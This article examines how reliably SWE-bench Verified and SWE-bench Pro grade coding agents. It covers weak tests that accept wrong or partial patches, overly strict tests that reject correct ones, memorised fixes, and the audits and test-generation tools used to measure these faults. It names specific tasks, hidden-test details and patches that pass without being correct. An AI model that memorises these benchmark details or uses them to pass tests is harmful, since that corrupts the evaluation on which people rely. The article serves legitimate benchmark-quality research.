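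To find such tasks, OpenAI had 93 developers with Python experience review 1,699 randomly sampled SWE-bench tasks, with three reviewers per task. The reviewers judged whether the issue was too vague and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions, and rated the severity of each problem from 0 to 3. OpenAI removed a task if any reviewer rated either problem 2 or 3. It acknowledged that this rule would discard some good tasks, but preferred to be confident about the ones that remained.

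Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. These and other faults removed 68.3% of the sample, leaving about 540 tasks. For the final 500, OpenAI kept as many as it could of the tasks that reviewers expected to take more than an hour and chose the rest at random.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified, partly because Verified has a smaller share of long tasks. Reviewers estimated that about 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer an hour or more, compared with fewer than 10% in Verified. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated length, which suggests that the screening removed tasks that were impossible and not just difficult.

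The reviewers did not rate whether the tests would accept wrong solutions, although they could mention it in a comment box. For example, the tests for the `kernS` task received the best possible rating because they check exactly the input in the issue. This is fair to valid solutions, but a patch that handles only that input would also pass. Yu and colleagues later found 26 tasks in Verified with inadequate tests. In June 2025, Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of Verified's tasks had some flaw, but a later audit by OpenAI was less favourable.

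### What SWE-bench Pro adds to the issue

OpenAI removed tasks in which the issue and the tests did not match. For SWE-bench Pro, Deng and colleagues rewrote the issues instead. They took pairs of consecutive commits, which are saved versions of a repository, and split the edits into a test patch and a gold patch, as in SWE-bench. One commit, for example, had only a single line of description about importing contacts in the vCard 4.0 format, and a person expanded it into a full issue with the expected behaviour and steps to reproduce the problem.

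The changes are larger than in SWE-bench, averaging 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, and no repository supplies more than 100 tasks. Engineers built the environments. The team then ran the developers' tests several times on the gold patch and dropped tasks with inconsistent results. Reviewers also removed fail-to-pass tests that were too broad or unrelated to the task.

Each task also comes with a list of requirements, which people wrote while consulting the hidden tests. For example, if a test checks the exact text of an error message, the requirements give that text. If the tests call new functions or classes, an interface description gives their names, locations, inputs and outputs. This lets SWE-bench Pro keep tasks that SWE-bench had tried to exclude because an agent couldn't guess the names.

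Deng and colleagues print a complete example from Open Library, a project to create a web page for every published book. The issue proposes using Google Books as an additional source when Amazon has no information. The requirements name the file that should contain the function `stage_from_google_books` and give the two settings a request must have before the program may use Google Books. The interface description lists four functions and two classes, and even specifies that one class should process items from a queue.

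To measure the effect of this text, Deng and colleagues ran two models with and without it. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the tasks with the requirements and interface, but 8.4% with the issue alone. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. The researchers attribute the drop to false rejections, since agents with fewer instructions produce more varied solutions and the tests accept only a narrow range.

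That must be part of the explanation, because an agent that chooses another function name will fail tests that call the original one. But the additional text also makes the work easier by telling the agent which parts of the program to change and settling design questions that it might have got wrong by any standard. The experiment can't separate these effects. That would require examining the failed patches written without the requirements and counting how many were acceptable solutions to the issue.

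The added text therefore changes what the benchmark measures. In SWE-bench, the agent has to work out from a user's complaint what the user needs, where the fault is and how the program should behave once it is fixed. In SWE-bench Pro, a person who has seen the finished solution has already done some of that work. Deng and colleagues say they are testing whether models can implement a change from detailed instructions, not whether they can resolve ambiguity. Programmers do both, so a high score on Pro doesn't show that an agent can handle an ambiguous request.

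SWE-bench Verified also changes what is measured, because it leaves out vague issues, which programmers often have to deal with. *SWE-rebench V2* automates an approach closer to SWE-bench Pro's. For pull requests without a linked issue, it generates a problem statement from the pull request's description and patch, so the statement could reveal details of the solution.

More detailed instructions can help only with false rejections. They don't add tests, so a patch that misses an untested requirement still counts as resolved.

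## Wrong patches that pass the tests

Wrong patches were a problem in automated program repair long before code agents existed. When Qi and colleagues re-examined the patches reported for three older repair programs, GenProg, RSRepair and AE, they found that most failed the tests meant to select them. Errors in the evaluation scripts had hidden these failures. Wu and colleagues note that when the program being repaired was the PHP interpreter, the patched interpreter helped determine whether its own tests passed.

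The overwhelming majority of the patches were also wrong, and most amounted to deleting a feature. If a test checks only that a program no longer crashes on a certain input, removing the code that crashed is enough to pass. Qi and colleagues built a program called Kali that could only remove functionality, and it produced at least as many test-passing patches as the three earlier programs.

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues objected that researchers were judging repairs with the same tests that had guided the repair tools. Those tests cannot distinguish a correct patch from one that merely fits them, so the team judged patches with a second, independent set. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break tests as to fix them. They also found that novice programmers overfitted too, and that the tools did no worse.

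An agent on SWE-bench does not see the hidden tests, so it cannot fit its patch to them in the same way. A partial fix can still pass, because these tests check so little. Agents also write their own tests and revise their patches until those tests pass, which brings back the problem of fitting patches to tests. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues on 449 tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 229 patches that passed a set of generated tests, but 50 of them failed the benchmark's hidden tests. After the model revised its work using the generated tests, 251 patches passed them, but 64 of those failed the hidden tests. The revision therefore led to a net increase of eight patches that passed both sets of tests and 14 that passed only the generated tests.

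Adding tests helps only if someone knows the correct results. Wu and colleagues describe a repair method called UnsatGuided, which derived additional tests from the faulty program's behaviour. It reduced newly broken behaviour in 16 of 19 relevant cases, but it improved incomplete fixes in only two cases and made them worse in two others. Researchers who add tests to SWE-bench therefore take the expected results from the gold patch.

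### Code that never runs and results that nobody checks

Developers write tests to confirm a fix they have just made, so they have little reason to anticipate every wrong fix that somebody else might write. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes two resulting gaps. The tests may never run some of the code that a fix affects, or they may run it without checking whether it behaves properly.

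The fix for the task django-11095 adds a method called `get_inlines()`, which chooses additional forms for an administration page. Programmers can use the default version or replace it with their own. Li and colleagues found that the developers' test uses a replacement and never runs the default, so a patch with a broken default would pass. In the 211 tasks for which they wrote more tests, the original tests ran an average of 40.8% of the lines in the code around the fix. The additional tests raised this to only 51.6%.

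The task django-10973 shows how a test can run a line without checking what it does. The issue asked Django to pass a database password to PostgreSQL's command-line program through an environment variable, a named setting that a program receives when it starts. Environment variables must be text, so the gold patch uses `str(passwd)` to convert the password. The developers' test runs this line, but its password is "secret", which is already text. Yu, Cao and colleagues found 25 agent patches that left out the conversion and passed. These patches would fail if the password were entered as the number 123456.

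It's debatable whether those 25 patches are wrong. The issue asked for a new way of passing the password and did not mention numbers. A programmer could reasonably say that Django should handle a numeric password anyway, or that the user should have put it in quotation marks.

Li and colleagues examined a random sample of 77 tasks whose tests had accepted a deliberately faulty patch. The tests tried too few inputs in 43 tasks, skipped a path through the changed code in 15, used checks that were too weak in 13, and ran in an unrealistically clean environment in the other six. Making the tests run every line would therefore fix only some of these weaknesses.

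### Comparing patches by eye

In October 2024, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues published *SWE-Bench+*, an early attempt to count wrong patches that pass the tests. They compared 251 passing patches from SWE-agent, a code agent, running with GPT-4, against the gold patches. They judged 32 incorrect and 37 incomplete, and another nine changed different files or functions from the gold patch. Together, these were 31% of the passing patches. On SWE-bench Verified, they judged 25 of 112 passing patches (22%) incorrect or incomplete.

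Three people checked each patch independently, but comparing code by eye is unreliable. Their example of an incorrect fix is for an issue that asked for a way to go through the items of Django's `OrderedSet`, a collection that keeps its items in order, backwards. The researchers objected that the gold patch reverses a whole dictionary (which stores values under keys), while the agent's patch reverses only the keys. But going through a Python dictionary backwards means going through its keys backwards, so both patches should give the same items. The nine patches that change code in other places are not necessarily wrong either, since programmers can often fix a bug in more than one place.

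### PatchDiff

Running the code gives firmer evidence than reading it. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, tested 877 plausible patches that three agents had produced for SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers edited, so the researchers also ran each project's other tests. They ignored tests of coding style and excluded flaky tests by running the relevant tests 20 times with the gold patch. Of the agents' patches, 68 failed a test that the gold patch passed.

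One of the 68 was for django-13279, which requires Django to store session data in an older format when a certain setting is on. The agent's patch wrote data that Django's existing function for the older format could not read. A test for that function already existed, but in a file that SWE-bench did not run.

To find mistakes that no existing test would reveal, the team built PatchDiff, which looks for inputs on which an agent's patch and the gold patch behave differently. It skips patches that are identical apart from comments, and then proceeds as follows:

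1. Run the project's tests with each patch and record which functions call one another. This identifies functions that a test calls directly and that lead to the changed code. PatchDiff keeps up to ten of them, preferring those closest to the change.
2. Give a language model, GPT-4o mini, both patches and the surrounding code, with examples of how existing tests reach the function. Ask for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other, and collect ten answers per function.
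3. If a test fails with both patches, ask the model to repair it, at most twice.
4. Run each surviving test 20 times with each patch. Keep it only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches. Running all the developers' tests had not caught 215 of them.

In the task sympy-22714, for instance, a user had switched off SymPy's automatic simplification and tried to create a point with coordinates 1 and 2. SymPy raised the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted". The agent CodeStory stopped the error by skipping the check whenever simplification was off. The user's example then worked, but SymPy also accepted points with imaginary coordinates. The gold patch fixed the check instead. PatchDiff's test creates a point with an imaginary coordinate and checks that SymPy raises an error, which happens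 only with the gold patch.

A patch can differ from the gold patch and still be correct, so the researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Half of the incorrect patches did what the issue asked but broke something else. Of the four correct patches, two differed only because the gold patch contained unrelated changes, and the other two failed tests whose inputs the program was never meant to handle.

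Most of the undecided cases depended on details missing from the issue. In matplotlib-25311, a user could not save a figure to a file because one of its parts held a link to the canvas, the object that draws the figure on the screen. CodeStory's patch dropped the link on saving and left it empty after loading, whereas the gold patch made the canvas available again. The issue doesn't specify whether the canvas should be available after loading, so Wang and colleagues could not judge whether CodeStory's patch was correct.

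Their headline estimate is that about 11% of plausible patches are wrong. This depends on extending the result for the 77 inspected patches to all 260:

```
wrong patches among the 260 that differ:    260 × 22/77 ≈ 74
failed the developers' other tests,
but PatchDiff found no difference:          23
estimated share of plausible patches:       (74 + 23) / 877 ≈ 11%
```

Removing that many patches would lower the agents' scores by a little over six percentage points on average. The calculation assumes that wrong patches are as common among the 183 uninspected patches as among the 77, and it counts all 51 undecided patches as correct. If all 51 were wrong, it would give 31%. Wrong patches that PatchDiff did not detect would raise either figure.

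The study found 79 wrong patches without extrapolation, or 9% of the 877. Of these, 68 failed the developers' tests, and only the inspection revealed the other 11.

### UTBoost's additional tests

UTBoost, the project by Yu, Zhu and colleagues that repaired SWE-bench's log parsers, also used GPT-4o to write new tests. The model was given the issue, the existing tests and an outline of the repository's files. It chose files where more tests might belong, then functions and lines within them, and then wrote the tests. It produced 61 sets of tests per task, mostly at settings that encourage varied answers.

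UTBoost then ran the new tests with the gold patch and with agent patches that had already passed the original tests. If the results differed, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests were inadequate. In seaborn-3010, a task from a charting library, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing values. The developers' test had missing values in both columns. A patch from IBM's agent removed the missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns ended up with different lengths. It passed the developers' test but failed UTBoost's, in which only one column had a missing value.

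The new tests exposed weaknesses in 26 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Agents had submitted 584 patches for these tasks that passed the original tests, and 92 of them failed the new ones. Those 92 patches came from 45 agents, so the average agent lost only about two tasks out of 500. On SWE-bench Lite, 170 of the 599 patches that had passed the original tests for 23 tasks failed the new ones.

UTBoost could find a weakness only if some agent had submitted a patch that exploited it. About 18% of the Verified tasks had no passing patch at the time, so UTBoost could not test them. A better agent might later pass those tasks with an incorrect patch.

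### SWE-ABS

SWE-ABS has a language model write deliberately wrong patches, then writes tests to catch them. This is meant to expose weaknesses in a benchmark's existing tests before an agent's wrong patch passes them. Yu, Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 for most of the work.

The model first writes a broader set of tests, using the issue, the gold patch and the developers' tests. It then reviews the new tests for details that another correct patch might not share. In astropy-13033, for example, one new test required the exact wording of an error message. The model replaced it with a test that checks for the words "expected" and "found" and the relevant column names.

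Next, SWE-ABS works out which code the new tests ought to run. It uses program slicing, a way of finding the lines that a change depends on or affects. Suppose that a patch changed this line of the repaired `parse_duration`:

```
minutes = text.rstrip("m")
```

The slice would include the earlier line that removes the hours from `text`, because that line determines what `rstrip` receives. It would also include the function's last line, which uses `minutes` to calculate the answer. SWE-ABS measures coverage, meaning which lines in the slice the tests run, and prompts the model to write tests for the rest. The slice stays inside the function or class that the patch changed, so SWE-ABS can miss damage elsewhere in the project.

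The second stage deals with code that the tests run but don't properly check. For each task, the model writes up to two altered versions of the gold patch, called mutants. Each should be subtly wrong but still pass the developers' tests. A majority vote of three model judgements then determines whether the mutant concerns the issue and whether it behaves differently from the gold patch. People agreed with the judgement about behaviour for 98 of 100 sampled mutants.

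SWE-ABS adds another test when a wrong mutant passes the new tests, and loosens a test when a mutant that behaves just like the gold patch fails it. In astropy-14365, the task about lower-case commands in QDP files, one mutant recognised "NO" and "no" as missing values but not "No". The developers' tests did not include "No", so the mutant passed. The user had complained only about commands, but QDP generally ignores case, so failing to recognise "No" is probably a bug.

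Yu, Cao and colleagues applied the finished tests to 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents on Verified at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%, and affected 251 of the 500 tasks. The top agent, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth.

| Tests added to the originals | Tasks with a newly rejected patch | Average fall in score |
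|---|---|---|
| Broader tests by GPT-5 | 190 | 10.3 points |
| With tests for lines that had not run | 198 | 11.3 points |
| With tests aimed at mutants | 251 | 14.6 points |

Most of the fall came from having a strong model write more tests. Covering the remaining lines in the slice added only one point, while the mutants added more than three. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that many weak tests already run the relevant code.

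### Different tests reject different patches

PROBE, a system by Li and colleagues, also makes faulty versions of the gold patch and writes tests that distinguish them from the original. It creates some faults with 32 fixed rules, such as reversing a condition or swapping "and" with "or", and uses GPT-5 mini to generate the rest. In 385 of the 500 Verified tasks, at least one faulty version passed the developers' tests. The fixed rules produced such a version in only 50 tasks, while the language model did so in 380.

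PROBE's 1,014 new tests rejected 329 patches from ten leading agents, or about 8.5% of those that had passed, and the agents' scores fell by 4.2 to 9.0 points. The 8.5% is much lower than the 77% of tasks that can accept a wrong patch because PROBE searches for mistakes that the original tests miss, whereas an agent tries to fix the bug. Two more runs of the whole process rejected 312 and 353 patches, so randomness in the model's answers does not greatly affect the total.

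Li and colleagues also reran UTBoost with GPT-5 mini. Most of the agents they graded also appear in the results for SWE-ABS, including these three:

| Agent | Original tests | UTBoost rerun | PROBE | SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code** | 78.8% | 75.6% | 72.4% | 62.2% |
| **live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro** | 77.4% | 75.4% | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| **Atlassian Rovo Dev** | 76.8% | 73.4% | 68.8% | 61.2% |

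PROBE rejected 32 of TRAE's 394 passing patches, while SWE-ABS rejected 83. Either PROBE missed many wrong patches, SWE-ABS rejected many acceptable ones, or both. Across the ten agents, UTBoost rejected 129 patches and PROBE rejected 329, but only 14 patches appeared in both groups. If neither rejected acceptable patches, each missed most of the wrong patches the other found, and the true number of wrong patches is higher than either total.

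SWE-bench Pro has harder tasks and longer instructions than Verified, but wrong patches can also pass its tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues ran SWE-ABS on a sample of 150 Pro tasks that at least one agent had passed, and it rejected patches in 97 of them. Scores on the sample fell by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than on Verified.

One auditor, partly using Claude, reviewed 100 randomly chosen SWE-bench Pro tasks and found overly lenient tests more often than any other fault. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, is to let people register with only an invitation and no email address. Both of its tests supply an email address, so a patch that still requires one could pass. The developers had changed existing tests to fit the new code but hadn't added one for the new feature.

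To pass a Pro task from Flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, an agent even has to reproduce the developers' mistake. They had made the condition "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and Pro's tests come from the version before they corrected it. One test applies "is not one of" to the number 3 and the list 5, 3.14159 and 4. The correct result is "true", but the test requires "false".

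### Why a lower score does not prove that patches are wrong

All these studies report that scores fell after they added tests, but the drop is evidence of wrong patches only if the new tests are fair. As Wu and colleagues point out, adding tests can't raise a score if the patches stay the same and the tests give consistent results, because any patch that passes the larger set must also pass the smaller one. An unfair test, such as one that required an arbitrary variable name, would also lower scores.

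Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected SWE-ABS's new tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks with tests that required incidental details of the gold patch, even though the model had already reviewed its own tests for that fault. In the task pytest-7205, the testing tool pytest crashed when displaying a certain type of data. The gold patch displays the data safely and shortens the result to 42 characters. The issue did not specify that limit, and the function the developers used normally allows 240 characters, but one new test rejected any result longer than 42.

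The team revised or removed the faulty tests before calculating the main results, so the 2,184 rejections exclude patches that failed only the original versions of those tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues call 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but Wu and colleagues note that the figure counts tasks with unfair tests. The share of good patches that SWE-ABS rejects could be higher or lower than that.

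Even after the repairs, the 53 tasks account for 23% of the rejections, though they are only about a tenth of all tasks. Leaving them out reduces the total number of rejections from 2,184 to 1,683. Agents may simply get these tasks wrong more often, but some of the repaired tests may also still be too strict.

The researchers also examined 100 rejected patches by hand. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, and divided the rest among smaller categories such as wrong data types. Some of the mistakes are clear. In sphinx-8265, an agent's patch made a documentation tool print the Python expression `A[()]` as `A[]`, which is not valid Python.

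However, this exercise sorted the patches by type of error without testing whether each one was wrong. The published categories have no label for correct or undecided patches, unless some are among the four labelled "other". Wang and colleagues allowed both answers and used them for 55 of their 77 patches. The two samples are not directly comparable, because SWE-ABS is meant to remove unfair tests, while PatchDiff looks for any difference. But both take their expected results from the gold patch, and many issues leave the same kinds of detail unspecified.

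An older experiment, described by Wu and colleagues, gives some idea of how often such tests raise false alarms. Researchers generated tests from the developers' fixes and ran them on 257 patches that people had labelled correct. The tests flagged 16 of the patches as wrong. On a second look, ten had been mislabelled and the other six, more than a third of those flagged, were false alarms.

The most persuasive rejections are the 68 in which a patch failed the project's existing tests. People wrote those tests to protect behaviour they cared about, and the gold patch shows that a programmer could fix the issue without breaking it. PROBE's rejections also held up well when Li and colleagues inspected a sample by hand. SWE-ABS's much larger total needs a similar check of a random sample, with "correct" and "undecided" among the possible answers. Until then, 62.2% is TRAE's score on a stricter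 test, and the share of tasks it solved could be higher or lower.

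## Correct patches that the tests reject

Developers' tests can require details that the issue never mentions, as some of the SWE-ABS tests did. A developer who adds a test to a pull request has just finished the fix, and the test only has to confirm that this fix works. It can call a new function by name or check the exact wording of an error message, because both already exist. This does no harm within the project, where nobody will run the test on a different fix, but a benchmark runs it on every agent's patch.

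### Requirements missing from the issue

The task pylint-4551 concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a Python program. A user reported that pyreverse ignores type hints, the notes in Python code that state what type of value a variable should hold. The user's example was a class with the argument `a: str = None`, and the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`. The developers put the code that reads the hints into a new function called `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it:

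```
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

An agent might solve the problem inside an existing function, or give the new function a different name. Python then stops at this line with an `ImportError` and never reaches the tests in the file, so they all fail even if the diagrams are correct. SWE-bench's filter for import errors should have excluded this task, because the same line also fails on the unfixed code, but the task passed both the filter and the later human screening for Verified.

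In sympy-18199, the agent sees only one of the three issues that the tests cover. It concerns SymPy's function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)`, which looks for numbers *x* such that *x* to the power *n* leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. A user noticed that `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` misses the solution *x* = 0, which is valid because 17 × 17 is divisible by 17. Adding zero to the solutions whenever *p* divides *a* would fix this. However, the developers' pull request fixed all three issues and also made the function work when *p* is not prime. OpenAI found that models often fix the described issue correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

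OpenAI called the tests in pylint-4551 "narrow" and those in sympy-18199 "wide", and later renamed the categories "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts". The newer names make the remedy clearer, since sympy-18199 would be a fair task if the agent received all three issues.

Other cases are less obvious. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes django-16667, in which a form field for choosing dates crashes if someone submits an enormous year. The hidden test requires the field to return "0-0-0", but the issue doesn't specify a return value, and for other invalid dates the field already returns whatever the user submitted. An agent that follows this pattern prevents the crash but fails the test. In pylint-4661, a user asked the developers to follow a standard that puts a program's data in `~/.local/share/`. The developers used the cache directory instead, and the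 test requires it. None of the 30 highest-scoring agents on Verified passed this task.

### Why unfair tests are hard to find

A wrong patch that passes a test shows that the test is too weak. Aggarwal and Hu point out that there is no such demonstration for a test that is too strict. A patch that fails may be wrong, so someone has to decide from an informally worded issue whether it should have passed.

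A reviewer also has to think of a good solution that differs from the developers'. Olivia Watkins, a researcher at OpenAI, said in Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified* that this is much easier with a capable agent's best attempt to compare against. The developers who screened the tasks for Verified in 2024 had far fewer good attempts to learn from, because agents were much weaker then.

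### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI returned to the benchmark in February 2026 with an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. Watkins believed that the reviewers could also see the models' solutions. The audit found material faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

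| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests require a particular implementation** | 49 | 35.5% |
| **Tests check behaviour that the description omits** | 26 | 18.8% |
| **Other** | 7 | 5.1% |

The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the 500 in Verified. If the audit's verdicts are right, this is a minimum for the whole benchmark, because some of the 362 unaudited tasks may be faulty too. The minimum is 15% if we count only the faults in the first two rows of the table, which clearly lead to false rejections.

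The 59.4% can't be applied to those 362 tasks. Unfair tests make agents fail, so they will be more common among the tasks an agent fails than in the benchmark as a whole. Suppose 100 of the 500 tasks had unfair tests, and o3 struggled with 80 of these and with 60 of the 400 fair ones. An audit of those 140 difficult tasks would find unfair tests in 57% of them, although the rate across all 500 would be 20%. Wu and colleagues consider OpenAI's sample informative about how grading goes wrong, but would want a representative sample before estimating how often it does.

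Agents can still pass some faulty tasks. Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, responded to the audit on Hacker News by saying that Verified was now saturated, with a top score of 93.9%. An agent with that score fails about 31 tasks, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 that OpenAI found faulty. It may have guessed what the developers did or seen their fix during training, which OpenAI's probes suggest is common. Another user pointed out that Press had not addressed the complaint about unfair tests.

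### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro adds requirements to each issue, but its tests can still reject correct patches. The Decoder reports that in one task from Open Library, the description specified a single space where the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

For the audit it published in July 2026, OpenAI ran an automated filter over the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts by models. The filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, which then went through two separate reviews:

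- Agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and study the surrounding code, which sometimes settles a question that the instructions leave open. A researcher then made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five software engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before they looked at the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

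OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark because of them. That figure includes both false rejections and false acceptances. Overly strict tests, instructions that omit requirements and misleading instructions can all cause false rejections. The fourth fault, tests that cover too little of the requested feature, causes false acceptances. The engineers judged poor coverage to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Without those tasks, the figures are 24.7% and 23.3%, so the two reviews nearly agree on how many tasks might reject correct patches. The split is approximate because the engineers often found several faults in one task.

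These percentages are closer to a rate for the whole benchmark than the 59.4% was, because the filter examined every task, not just the difficult ones. They could still be too low, because tasks that the filter passed did not receive the deeper review.

### Scale AI's revision

The post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* criticised the benchmark after OpenAI first recommended it. A commenter who had also audited the full set put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%, and reported raising the matter with the project but getting no answer.

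Scale AI's fullest response was a new version of the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's 30% figure without disputing it. The team, from Scale AI and the AI company Reflection AI, reviewed all 731 tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89. The repaired and discarded tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, but most of the changes had nothing to do with unfair requirements. For 223 tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files, for example to stop the harness from running a whole repository's tests when only one package mattered.

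In 141 tasks, the tests required something that the instructions didn't state, and in 15 more they contradicted the instructions. Together that is 156 tasks, or 21%, which is close to the share in OpenAI's audit once coverage faults are excluded. Some of the 156 may not have caused a false rejection, because many of the repairs came from a final check that added to the instructions any exact value or wording the tests enforced.

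One repaired task comes from Vuls, a vulnerability scanner, and involves listing the applications installed on a Mac. The hidden test includes an application stored as `Sample.app` whose display name can't be read, and it passes only if the program reports "Sample". Agents reported "Sample.app" because the instructions didn't include the rule to remove the extension. No agent had solved the task in the team's earlier runs. After the team added the rule, all five systems it tested succeeded.

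That is good evidence that the missing rule caused the failures, because the hidden test stayed the same. The team never changed a test to suit the instructions. If a test depended on how the developers had written their code, the team discarded the task, since explaining the requirement would have given away the solution. For each instruction repaired in the main audits, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch wrote a solution from the new text. The team kept the repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This shows that someone who hasn't seen the gold patch can pass, although another sensible solution might still fail.

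### An estimate for every task

Both of OpenAI's audits began by looking for problems. Aggarwal and Hu instead examined every task in Verified and every public task in Pro. For each task, they asked whether the fail-to-pass tests would pass for every correct fix that competent developers working in the repository might write after reading the task, without seeing the tests or the original fix.

Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, scored each task from 1 to 4. A score of 1 or 2 means every reasonable correct fix would pass. A 3 means the tests require one specific visible result, such as an exact message, when others would also be acceptable. A 4 means the tests depend on how the fix was written, as in pylint-4551. The researchers flagged a task only if both models gave it at least a 3.

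They first tried the method on tasks with known answers. It flagged 89% of the tasks that people had already found too strict, and 4% of those that both reviewers and agents had treated as fair. These were clear cases, so the error rates for borderline tasks could be higher. The models also couldn't see the repository, where an existing convention might settle a detail that looks arbitrary.

The method flagged 117 tasks in Verified (23%) and 258 in Pro (35%). It flagged 85% of the Verified tasks that none of the 30 leading agents had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the agents had solved. A sample of failures therefore greatly exaggerates the share of tasks flagged overall.

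Aggarwal and Hu then tested the flags by running code. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the test requirements that the issues didn't support, and checked that the new tests still rejected the unfixed code and accepted the gold patch. They then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only fail-to-pass tests on the flagged tasks, and 1,331 (61%) passed.

Some of the 1,331 are convincing. In django-11790, the length limit on a username field had disappeared from the login page. The original test requires the program to store the limit as the number 255, so a patch that stores it as the text "255" fails, even though both produce the same web page. Other loosened tests are too permissive. The new test for pylint-4661 would accept the folder `/tmp/pylint`, which nothing in the issue supports.

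Looser tests always let more patches through, so the researchers also had the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the test should cover. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of wrongly rejected patches in the flagged tasks. The higher rate for flagged tasks is still evidence that the flags are informative, though the model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges.

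### Evidence that false rejections are rare

Two other checks found much less wrong with Verified. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, whether they would merge agents' patches. Their reviews included 31 patches, for 27 issues, that had failed the benchmark's tests. Only one of those issues had a rejected patch that the maintainers considered valid.

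Brand and Denain (2025) estimated the 5% to 10% range for Epoch AI in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*. They found 85 tasks that none of the top five agents had solved, inspected 40 of them and judged 14 invalid because the issue was unclear or the tests were too restrictive. If the same share of all 85 tasks is invalid, they make up about 6% of the benchmark. If that rate also holds for tasks that only one or two of the agents had solved, the total is 10%. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its SWE-bench Verified page, but still quotes the estimate.

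| Source | Tasks examined | What counted | Found | Share of all 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | Material fault in the tests or description | 82 | At least 16% |
| **Brand and Denain** | 40 of the 85 that no top agent solved | Unclear issue or overly restrictive tests | 14 | 5% to 10% |
| **Aggarwal and Hu** | All 500 | Some reasonable correct fix would fail | 117 | 23% |
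| **METR** | 27 with a failed patch | Maintainers considered a failed patch valid | 1 | No estimate |

The 59.4% and 5% to 10% figures differ mostly because they are shares of different totals. As shares of the whole benchmark, they are at least 16% and 5% to 10%, so OpenAI's estimate of faulty tasks is still roughly twice as high.

Neither sampling nor Brand and Denain's definition of an invalid task explains that remaining gap. They inspected tasks that no top agent had solved, where unfair tests should be especially common, yet they judged only 35% invalid. They also deliberately set a strict standard to get an upper estimate. For example, they counted one task as invalid because the issue mentioned negative hours while the tests also covered negative minutes. Many programmers would expect a good fix to handle both, and on Aggarwal and Hu's scale, closely related inputs to the same function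 count as fair.

A likelier explanation is the depth of the review. OpenAI had at least six engineers study each task, and any of them could raise a fault for the second team to check. Brand and Denain also assumed in their extrapolation that tasks solved by three or more of the five agents had no faults. Agents can pass an unfair test by happening to make the same choice as the developers, so that group would include some faulty tasks. So 16% to 23% seems a better estimate for Verified than 5% to 10%, at least if a task counts as faulty whenever its tests could reject a reasonable solution.

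METR's maintainers judged individual patches, whereas Aggarwal and Hu flagged tasks with unfair tests. A patch that fails an unfair test may also be wrong, in which case the rejection was correct. Maintainers also turn down working code that is badly written. The choice of projects probably made little difference. METR's maintainers came from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, and Aggarwal and Hu flagged 22 of the 95 Verified tasks from those projects, the same 23% as for the whole benchmark.

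A rough calculation makes the two studies comparable. The 30 agents in Aggarwal and Hu's study failed 3,838 times in total, and 1,331 of those failures (35%) were patches that passed the loosened tests. METR's maintainers would have merged only about half of the agent patches that passed the original tests. If the same were true of the 1,331, a maintainer would merge about 17% of all failures. At that rate, METR would have found about five such patches among its 27 issues, but it found one.

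The 35% is an upper limit, however, and METR's sample was small. Even if the 27 issues had been chosen at random, one wrongly rejected patch would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 19%, and they weren't, because METR collected the patches during a pilot and a later check. METR's result is a reason to doubt that a third of agents' failures were correct patches, but it can't show that the tests in Verified are fair.

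## How grading errors and memorised fixes distort scores

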